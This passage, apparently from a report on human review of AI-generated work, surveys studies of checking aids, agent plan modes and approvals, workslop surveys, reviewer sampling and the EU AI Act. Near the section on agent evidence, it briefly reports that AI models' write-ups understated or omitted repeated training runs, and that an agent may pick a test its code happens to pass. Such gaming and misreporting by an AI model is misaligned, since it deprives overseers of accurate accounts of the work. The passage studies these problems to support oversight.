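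The steps describe what the code does, so the user still has to know what it should do. Anyone who knows the shop's refund terms would notice the mistake in "Count the days from the order date". But most managers would approve "match orders with parcels, then add up the amounts by region", which accurately describes the faulty sales analysis. They need to see the data to catch that mistake.

### Exposing intermediate results

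ColDeco, the spreadsheet tool from the initials example, can split a generated column into *helper columns*, each holding the result of one part of the calculation. In that example, one helper column joins the first and middle initials. It already contains missing values for people with no middle name, so the user can see which step failed.

ColDeco also groups rows by how the program behaves on them. It labels each value in a row by simple properties, such as whether it is missing, empty or positive, and puts rows with the same labels together. It shows one example from each group and the group's size. In a table of 20,000 names, the user would see just two rows, one with a correct abbreviation and one with a missing value.

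This works because the mistake is visible. But if a similar tool clustered the joined sales data, it would group both copies of order 103 with the ordinary South orders, since both have a valid region and a positive amount.

ColDeco's developers tested it with 24 people, who had up to seven minutes to decide whether each of four generated columns was right. Participants were correct in 43 of 48 attempts when the column had no mistakes, but in only 20 of 48 when a few rows were wrong. They ran out of time in 16 of the other 28 attempts and gave the wrong diagnosis in 12.

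Helper columns didn't clearly improve these results. On one faulty task, two of the 12 people with helper columns got the diagnosis right, compared with seven of the 12 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the developers suspect the task was a bad fit because users had to expand the formula four times to reach the relevant part. People still rated the feature 4.5 out of 5, and one called it a "show-your-work button". Everyone had the row clusters and written descriptions, so the study didn't measure how much ColDeco as a whole helps compared with an ordinary spreadsheet.

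LEAP, a programming environment, applies a similar idea to code. It shows the values of variables next to each line and updates them after each edit, a technique called *live programming*. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes a study in which eight people used LEAP with live values and nine used a version in which they had to run the code and print the values themselves.

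In one task, participants chose among five AI suggestions for a program to find the most common pair of letters in a text. If two pairs were equally common, the program was supposed to return the one that came first alphabetically, but none of the suggestions did this correctly. Three of the nine people without live values accepted a faulty suggestion. One of them had relied on a code comment stating that the program resolved ties alphabetically. None of the eight people with live values accepted a faulty suggestion, and five of them found the fault by noticing two pairs with the same count in the intermediate results.

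In a second task, three people without live values ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. All six failures in the study were in the group without live values, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21 for each task). Live values reduced mental effort on the second task but not on the first.

People with live values spent less time reading the code, and the difference was significant in the second task. Reading less is fine for a calculation someone will run once, but riskier for code that a company will keep, because the values show only what happens with the current data. For example, a refund program tested on an order that arrived the next day would show sensible values on every line, even if it mishandled other orders.

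### Directing attention to likely mistakes

Intermediate results give reviewers more to look at, whereas highlighting shows them where to look first. Highlighting is also more specific than labelling a whole passage as AI-generated, which made programmers look longer but did not point them to a particular line.

The simplest way to choose what to highlight is to use the model's own probabilities. A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. A copilot can highlight the tokens with low probabilities. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested this with 120 people, who used an AI search tool to work out which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In the last task, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement.

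| Highlighting | Correct choices in the last task |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red for low confidence | 53% |
| Red for low and green for high confidence | 58% |

Accuracy roughly doubled with highlights because more people searched again. Among people who asked for the whole comparison at once and got a wrong answer, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question with highlights, compared with two of 19 without them. Gordon and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that highlights help people spot wrong information faster, but the original paper reports that the extra searches took participants some time.

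The researchers had also made sure that the model had low confidence in the measurements it got wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a good warning, but not how often a model's low confidence coincides with its mistakes. The same system would colour a mistake green if the model had high confidence in it.

In code, low probability was a poor guide to errors. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports a study in which 30 programmers were asked to fix three pieces of faulty code. The highlights on low-probability tokens often marked places where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways, such as the start of a function or the name of a new variable. In one program, the highlights missed several obvious syntax errors. One participant saw so many highlights that they "completely ignored" them.

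The researchers compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those tokens, they had six other people repair the same code beforehand and marked whatever at least four of the six had changed.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
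| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits marked than with low-probability tokens marked, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The method is also an ideal case, because the likely edits came from six people repairing the copilot's answer. A copilot in real use would have to predict the edits, perhaps with an AI critic.

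Highlighting likely edits hardly seems to have changed how programmers in the study treated the rest of the code, despite the worry that people would stop checking it. With highlights, they left 87.1% of unmarked tokens alone. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens alone, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that highlights would have marked, which people often changed anyway. Excluding those tokens, using the study's other averages, raises the 79.3% to about 87%.

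One of the three tasks showed a more worrying sign. Deleting a single highlighted "0" made the program pass every test, but it still failed in an unusual case that the tests didn't cover. About as many people overlooked that case with likely edits highlighted as without. But they submitted their code sooner with those highlights, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with low-probability highlights. Two or three people in each group are too few to settle the question.

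### Linking claims to sources

Highlights mark doubtful statements but don't show a reviewer how to resolve the doubt. Gordon and colleagues recommend that copilots cite reliable sources, so that the reviewer can open the evidence directly. Each citation should link to the relevant passage. If the tenant's lawyer had to search all of *Marsh v. Calder Homes* for the quotation, they might miss that its paragraph begins "The tenant submits that".

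InkSync, a text editor by Philippe Laban and colleagues, combines links with warnings. It warns the writer when a suggested edit would add information that wasn't in the document, then helps the writer verify that information with a web search. It also records all the generated text so that somebody else can audit the document later. Kelley and colleagues list it among several interfaces for checking AI output that have often improved error detection, speed or users' opinions. InkSync attaches its warnings to particular statements, whereas people in their survey disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes.

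The third step would have given Deloitte's reviewers a short list of references to look up, because it would have recorded which ones a copilot had completed.

However, a link helps only if someone opens it. The car experiment suggests that many people won't. Most of those who got a wrong answer without a highlight did not search again, although searching was the whole task and took a few seconds. A link can also do harm if readers take its presence as proof. A copilot could reduce this risk by showing the supporting sentence next to the claim, though the reviewer would still have to open the source to see its context.

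Links can also connect an output to the user's request. Gordon and colleagues describe nl2spec, a tool that translates a written requirement into a logical formula and shows which words each part of the formula came from. In the refund example, a similar display could connect the number 14 in the code to "14-day limit" in the prompt. The order date would not connect to any words in the prompt, so the user could see that the agent had made that choice by itself.

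### Showing the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might find a mistake by following it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that mainstream products often hide these steps, so most people have had no chance to develop a method for inspecting them. Two recent experiments tested how best to display the steps, and their results seem to conflict.

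In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. One format was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and presented the same reasoning as highlighted text, simplified code or a graph connecting each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

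| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 s |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text, while the differences in time could be due to chance. Accuracy in judging whether a solution was correct is a weak measure, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty, and a student who rejected every solution unread would have been right 90% of the time. Finding the faulty step is a better measure because it is much harder to guess, and the graph had its largest advantage there. But the interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity, which may explain part of that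 advantage.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 participants to judge GPT-5 answers presented in six styles. Participants did best with simple step-by-step reasoning in plain text, locating a planted error 95.5% of the time and reporting a nonexistent one in 7.7% of correct answers. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, participants located only 57.1% of the errors and reported nonexistent ones in 19.2% of correct answers. Yet more participants chose this style as their favourite than any other.

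Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and improved its display, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each style, so the wording, length and amount of detail also varied. Lim and colleagues' samples were also small, and their false-alarm rates for the two styles would fit 2 and 5 out of 26 answers. Together, the results suggest that a good display can help people follow an argument, but that adding headings and plans to the text may not. They also show that designers shouldn't choose a format by asking users which they like.

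Displayed reasoning is also limited because it isn't necessarily how the model arrived at its answer. This hardly matters in maths, where a valid argument proves the result however the model found it. It matters more when a copilot recommends one of three suppliers, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its choice.

### Making people think first

A hurried reviewer can ignore any of these aids. A *cognitive forcing function* makes some thought unavoidable, for example by hiding the copilot's suggestion until the user has recorded their own answer, or by making them wait for it. A patient-message portal could ask the physician for a likely diagnosis before it displays the drafted reply. A physician who had typed "diabetic ketoacidosis" would be unlikely to approve a reply written for a stomach bug.

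Lim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance on AI. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that follows its users' preferences may remove the features that help users most.

Typing a diagnosis also takes time. In the NYU study mentioned earlier, drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, so a diagnosis that takes 15 seconds to type would cancel most of that saving. It would make more sense to require the diagnosis only for messages that describe new symptoms, and not for requests for repeat prescriptions. The portal would then need a way to tell these messages apart, and it will sometimes misclassify them.

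A gentler approach is to attach a critical question to the output. "Could one order have more than one parcel?" would be very useful to the sales manager because it points to a fact they can look up, whereas "Have you checked this carefully?" only lets them click "yes". Specific questions are harder to generate because the copilot has to identify which of its assumptions might be wrong. Gordon and colleagues also advise that co-audit tools prompt people for very specific input, and warn that people won't use a tool that takes too much effort.

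### Plans, checkpoints and approvals for agents

An agent may make dozens of decisions before its user sees anything. Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents therefore offer a *plan mode*, in which the agent proposes its steps and waits for approval before carrying them out.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for Excel that Microsoft has since released. While planning, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked clarifying questions and then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the steps, approve them all, or have the agent carry out only the first few. Each of the 24 participants did two similar tasks, one with plan mode and one without it. The tasks included creating a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

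| | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Requests to refine the finished work | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements stated after the agent had edited the workbook | 14% | 41% |
| Approximate text generated by the model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

People preferred plan mode on most measures, but the finished workbooks had similar contents. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the clarifying questions. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 changed anything in the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. Fourteen said they liked being able to edit the plan, so a feature can make people feel in control even if they never use it.

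This suggests that an agent should ask about the decisions it is unsure of instead of leaving the user to find them in a plan. "Should the 14 days start at the order or at delivery?" is easier to answer correctly than "Approve this plan?" But an agent can ask only about ambiguities it notices. Kumar and colleagues chose tasks with many acceptable answers and didn't count mistakes in the workbooks, so their study can't show whether plan mode makes outputs more accurate.

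An agent can still make mistakes when it carries out a sound plan. *Checkpoints* let the user stop partway and inspect the result. Six of the 24 participants used the option to run only some of the steps. According to Kumar and colleagues, most popular tools with plan modes lacked this option in June 2026. Checkpoints suit spreadsheets well because a half-finished workbook already contains something useful to inspect, while a half-finished program may not run.

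The best place for a checkpoint is just after a step that everything else depends on. In the sales analysis, that step is the join. If the manager checks the number of rows there, they can correct the mistake before the agent builds regional totals, charts and a board summary on it.

Agents can also make their finished work easier to review by delivering it in small pieces. In the refund example, a reviewer could then reject the payment library upgrade and keep the new refund rule. But pieces that look fine separately may fail together, so someone still has to run the complete feature. And if the agent waits for approval after every piece, it interrupts the user much more often.

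Each result should come with evidence that the reviewer can inspect. The refund page could come with the payment record from a test order, and the sales report with row counts and a comparison with the accounts. Software should record this evidence as the work happens, because an agent's summary can leave things out. In Epoch AI's research test, the logs recorded the repeated training runs that the models' write-ups understated or omitted. It is also better for the user to choose the evidence before the work starts, because an agent that chooses its own may select a test that its code happens to pass.

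Many agents also ask for permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command or opening a website. These requests lose their value if people approve them out of habit. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day, and one request in 500 is for a harmful action. The user sees a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. People tend to miss rare targets, so the user will probably approve the harmful one too.

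If only five of the 50 daily actions are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money, the agent could ask about those and do the rest in a copy of the project. As long as the harmful actions are among the five, one in 50 of its approval requests will be harmful, ten times the previous share. The weakness is that an action the designers wrongly classed as harmless will now run without anyone seeing it.

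Ma and colleagues observe that interfaces increasingly make it easy to waive approvals altogether. This trend is understandable if most approval requests are pointless, but users who turn them all off also lose the few that could have prevented serious harm.

### Ten principles and the evidence for them

Gordon and colleagues drew up ten design principles from discussions at and after their 2023 workshop. They cited several of the tools above as examples, including LEAP and the highlighted car search. The table shows which principles the studies in this section tested.

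| Principle | Tested? |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't rely only on the model to check itself | No, though the invented Avianca cases show the danger |
| 2. Cite reliable sources | Partly, through InkSync's warnings and searches |
| 3. Teach users to write effective prompts | Yes, with no significant gain in speed |
| 4. Use visuals as well as text | Yes, and a graph helped with school maths |
| 5. Let users choose between several options | No, since both LEAP groups saw several suggestions |
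| 6. Direct attention to the likeliest errors | Yes, with good results for car data and mixed ones for code |
| 7. Link parts of the output to the prompt or source | Only together with other features, as in the maths displays |
| 8. Involve two or more people | No |
| 9. Reuse tools made for checking human work | Partly, since live programming is older than copilots |
| 10. Make sure the tool repays users' time each week | No, because the studies were too short |

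The tenth principle is the most likely to determine whether people keep using a tool. Testing it would take weeks of ordinary work, because a display that saves a minute during an experiment may save no time in a job where most outputs are already right.

### Do checking aids create false assurance?

Critics can argue that these aids make matters worse, because a reviewer who sees tidy steps, source links and green numbers may feel that the checking has already been done. Gordon and colleagues also warn that people may rely too much on a co-audit tool if they don't understand what it covers or how accurate it is.

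Some evidence supports this. Several people who used the translated spreadsheet steps said the steps increased their trust, and one said that with experience "you get less worried". That trust would be misplaced whenever the steps accurately describe the wrong calculation. Lim and colleagues also found that for some of the most popular reasoning styles, people had high trust and little desire to verify.

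But other aids didn't raise confidence. People with helper columns were significantly less sure of their answers on the ColDeco task where they did worse. Confidence didn't differ significantly between the two LEAP groups, and coloured highlights had no clear effect on how reliable people thought the car search was. So whether an aid gives false assurance seems to depend on its design, and one that exposes awkward details may make people more doubtful.

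The best reply to the critics is that an aid should be compared with the review people would do without it, which is often poor. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, and a reviewer working alone finds six. With an aid that marks five of the ten, the reviewer finds 90% of the marked mistakes, or 4.5 on average. They then need to find only 1.5 of the five unmarked mistakes, or 30%, to match their unaided total. Their detection rate on the unmarked text could therefore fall by half, from 60% to 30%, before the aid did any harm.

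This reply works only if the marked and unmarked mistakes are equally serious. If the aid marks misspelled drug names and the reviewer then checks doses half as carefully, the reviewer may find more mistakes in total while patients become less safe.

Designers can reduce the danger of over-reliance by stating exactly what an aid has checked. A lawyer who sees a green tick labelled "verified" may stop reading. A message such as "Found 11 of 12 cases in the database; did not check what they say" shows the lawyer which case to look for and makes clear that someone still has to read the other 11.

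## Organising review in a team and measuring whether it works

In a team, the person who has to read those 11 cases may not be the person who asked for the draft. Suppose a manager has a copilot write a strategy memo and sends it to eight colleagues without reading it. The manager saves 90 minutes, but each colleague spends an extra 15 minutes working out what the memo means and which figures are right, so the team loses half an hour overall.

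### Workslop

Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the word *workslop* in 2025 for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't do the job. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 percent of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took about two hours to deal with, which BetterUp says is about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves.

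BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $75 per person per month.

*Workslop*, a preprint based on 962 desk workers, has similar results. Of these workers, 38% had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7% admitted sending some. Averaged over the whole sample, the loss is about 1.3 hours a month, or less than 1% of a full-time job. The two samples may overlap, so their agreement adds little evidence.

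The surveys also lack a comparison. Collins's main objection in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (2025) is that respondents weren't asked how much time they lost to poor work by people, or how much they gained from good AI work. Someone who sends bad AI memos today may have written bad memos before. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced a document. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many people feel burdened by colleagues' AI output, but they can't show that AI has slowed companies down overall.

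Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, blame workslop on heavy workloads and vague orders to use AI, so its senders aren't necessarily lazy. In their survey, 41% of employees said that leaders encouraged AI use without detailed instructions, and people who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to create workslop. These links are correlations, and Robichaux runs BetterUp, which sells help with such problems.

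Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About 990 described good and bad practice when coworkers send them AI-supported work. One asked, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" Of this group, 64% wanted the sender to read and verify the work first, and 22% wanted the sender to understand it well enough to explain and defend it.

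People wrote these answers in their own words, so those who didn't mention a point may still agree with it. A few objected that labels such as "AI-generated, please verify" pass the sender's job to the reader. Another respondent complained about colleagues who had an AI tool review code and added nothing of their own, since anyone could have run the tool.

### How code reviewers decide what deserves their time

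This problem is especially hard for open-source projects because strangers can send them work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Most had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written.

Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. They answered first for changes written by people and then for changes written by AI. The table shows how many chose "likely" or "very likely".

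| Type of change | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was widest for restructuring, where a change can alter behaviour that no test covers. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on explanation.

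Many reviewers also set conditions for starting a review. Two-thirds wanted the automated checks to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria to everyone. The most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request was a vague, generic description (65%), followed by missing tests and very large changes with no clear breakdown (51% each).

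Most respondents thought it fair to handle a submission more strictly when the submitter had left the explaining and testing to the reviewer, but not merely because AI had written the code. In 57% of the 128 usable answers about effort, reviewers said they gave more time and teaching to people who had visibly put in work themselves. A smaller group, 17%, wanted the same standard whatever tool the author had used. When asked about suspected low-effort pull requests from newcomers, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change, while only 13% would close pull requests that looked like unedited AI output.

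Such conditions can still shut out good contributors. A careful newcomer who uses AI to improve their English might submit a description that sounds generic, so a reviewer might never open the code. Rahman and colleagues cite research on 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' work fell 18% below its expected level as AI contributions increased.

The survey measured what reviewers say they do, and its questions mentioned low-effort AI submissions, which may have encouraged complaints. It also didn't test whether any of these conditions leads to better code.

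### Who reviews, and how much

The person who used the copilot is the natural first reviewer, because they know what they intended and can repair the output before anyone else spends time on it. Most of the Microsoft respondents also expected the user to do this. But people tend to miss gaps in their own requests, as the refund example showed, so a second review by someone with different knowledge is worthwhile when a missed mistake would be serious.

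Adding a reviewer helps less if each relies on the other. Suppose two people would each find 60% of mistakes when working alone. If they still do so when working together, and their misses are independent, they find 84% between them. But if each finds only 35% because a colleague will also look, together they find 58%, slightly less than one person working alone. The law centre in the *Ayinde* case had trusted the barrister's citations in much this way. Giving the reviewers different jobs should help. For example, the author could trace every figure while the colleague looks for what is missing.

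A team that can't review every output can choose which ones to review by risk. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs a week, of which 100 could do serious harm. It reviews all 100, plus a random 45 of the other 900. At 12 minutes each, this takes 29 hours instead of 200.

The random sample shows the team what it is letting through, though it prevents very little harm by itself. If 2% of the week's 900 outputs are flawed, the 45 sampled will include about one of those 18. After ten weeks, the team will have read 450 supposedly harmless outputs, about nine of them flawed, and can see whether any were more dangerous than expected.

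The case for sampling rests mostly on this arithmetic, with some support from practice. Some Microsoft respondents wanted checking to match the stakes, and the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied already reviewed bug fixes more often than tests.

### Protecting reviewers' time

Limits on the size and number of pull requests keep a backlog from making reviewers read less carefully. If a reviewer has ten hours a week and a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can handle 20 pull requests a week. If agents open 30, either the queue grows by ten a week or the reviewer cuts each review to 20 minutes. Shorter reviews are harder for managers to notice than a growing queue. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents proposed capping how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, and others wanted agents' changes split into stages. Nobody in the survey tested these rules,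 and a size limit could backfire if people split one change into pieces that make sense only together.

Teams can also require evidence from the submitter. A third of the 171 usable proposals for new rules asked for evidence suited to the change, such as screenshots for a new page or a plan for undoing a database change. This is more useful than a general demand for tests, and harder to satisfy with a fluent paragraph. In the sales example, the manager could send the report to the board with this note:

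> The total matches the accounts ($1,500), and the report counts five orders. I have not checked the regional split.

The note takes a minute to write and shows the next reader where to start. Evidence also seems to matter more than reputation. For newcomers' AI-written work, 81% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave high weight to testing evidence, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile.

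These practices work only if someone has time to review. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel in New Zealand to argue that the creator of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that the reviewer now does more than 80%. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but a company that plans staffing around the old division will leave its experts with far too little time. A company can address this simply by estimating review hours when a project starts and including them in its cost. *AI Debt* (2026) similarly argues for measuring AI's benefits across the whole workflow instead of by the first user's time savings.

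### Estimating what review misses

A team can count the mistakes it catches, but it needs an indirect method to estimate the ones it misses.

A team can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by planting known ones. Suppose it adds 20 to a batch of outputs and the reviewers find 12. Their estimated detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. If they also found 30 real mistakes in the same batch, the estimated number of real mistakes is 30/0.6 = 50, so they missed about 20.

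With only 20 planted mistakes, this is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the reviewers could have missed between 8 and 47 real mistakes.

The method also assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as real ones. People who invent mistakes often choose obvious ones, which makes reviewers look better than they are. It is safer to reuse real mistakes that earlier reviews missed, and to report the results by type:

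| Type of mistake | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 10 | 9 |
| Omission | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

If most of this copilot's real mistakes are omissions, the true detection rate is closer to 30% than 60%.

Reviewers should know that the team sometimes plants mistakes, but not when. Even so, the extra mistakes may keep them more alert than usual, since people find targets more easily when targets are common. The team also has to list the planted mistakes and remove every one before anybody uses the outputs, because leaving a fake drug dose in a patient's record would be worse than having no estimate.

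Another method uses two reviewers and no planted mistakes. Both review the same outputs without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 24 mistakes and the second finds 20, with 16 in common. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer finds two-thirds of all mistakes, then the 20 they found are two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 24 × 20 / 16 = 30

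If one reviewer finds 24 mistakes and another, working separately, finds 20, and 16 of these are the same, then the second reviewer found two thirds of the mistakes the first one found. The second reviewer's 20 are therefore probably about two thirds of all the mistakes, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different mistakes, so about two remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

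This calculation assumes that:

- the reviewers work independently
- each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the mistakes
- everything they report really is a mistake
- someone matches their reports correctly.

The first two assumptions usually fail because some mistakes are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. Suppose the outputs also contain ten omissions that neither reviewer knows enough to notice. The reviewers still find 24 and 20 mistakes, with 16 in common, and the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 40 and they have missed 12 mistakes instead of two. The estimate is therefore too low when reviewers miss the same mistakes. For example, two sales managers who both forget about split orders will agree closely and conclude that almost nothing is left to find.

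The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they might find only four of the same mistakes, and the formula would give 120. Reviewers who divide up the work, as suggested above, shouldn't use this estimate.

Planted mistakes can expose a blind spot that two similar reviewers share, as long as the person who plants them doesn't share it too. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and to have someone from another department choose the mistakes.

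### Measures that mislead

Most teams don't estimate missed mistakes. They look at numbers their software already records, which are hard to interpret.

| What changes | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate rises | Outputs have improved | Reviewers approve more without reading |
| Review time falls | Outputs are easier to check | Reviewers skim |
| Number of edits falls | Outputs need less repair | Reviewers overlook mistakes, or leave those that are tedious to fix |

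A team that approved everything unread would get ideal scores on all three. Managers who reward fast reviews or high acceptance make unread approval more likely. Rewarding long reviews or heavy editing doesn't work either, since neither guarantees careful checking.

These numbers are more useful with an estimate of how many mistakes reviewers miss. If acceptance rises and reviewers still find the same share of planted mistakes, the copilot has probably improved, but if that share falls, reviewers are probably paying less attention.

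Mistakes that turn up later, for example through a client's complaint or a bug fix, are also worth recording. They give a minimum for the number that review missed, but the count depends on somebody noticing them, so a team may have few complaints only because its clients don't check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require developers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

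Awareness is a minimal requirement. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but those given flawed advice still scored much lower. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

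Most copilots fall outside these rules. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems the rules cover include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A tool that ranks job applicants would therefore usually count as high-risk, while one that drafts code or client memos generally wouldn't.

The rules also don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Organisations that provide or use AI systems already have a broader duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

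### When the reviewer takes the blame

A company can name a human reviewer without giving that person much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation.

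Reviewers of AI output can be blamed for errors they didn't have time to catch. Suppose an insurer gives an employee 100 AI-drafted claim decisions a day and four hours to approve them. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each decision, when a proper review takes 12. If a wrong decision gets through, the records contain the employee's name but not the manager's decision to set a pace that made careful review impossible. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes have to "let it go", and that experts who resign may be replaced by junior staff who are quicker to trust AI and sign off.

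Companies should still name reviewers. Code reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted an identifiable person to answer for each change, because otherwise nobody might check it. The better answer to Elish's criticism is to match responsibility to control. A reviewer who is held responsible needs the expertise to judge the work, access to its sources, enough time, and the power to reject it without being punished for the delay. Whoever sets the volume and deadlines should share responsibility for the errors that reviewers miss. The Delaware judge applied a similar idea by fining the lawyer who filed the faulty brief rather than the staff he had told to check it.

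Planted mistakes can help settle who is at fault. If competent reviewers with the usual workload find only 60% of them, the company knows that its process will let many real mistakes through. The company can then give reviewers more time, give them less to review or openly accept the risk, but it can't fairly treat each missed mistake as one employee's carelessness.
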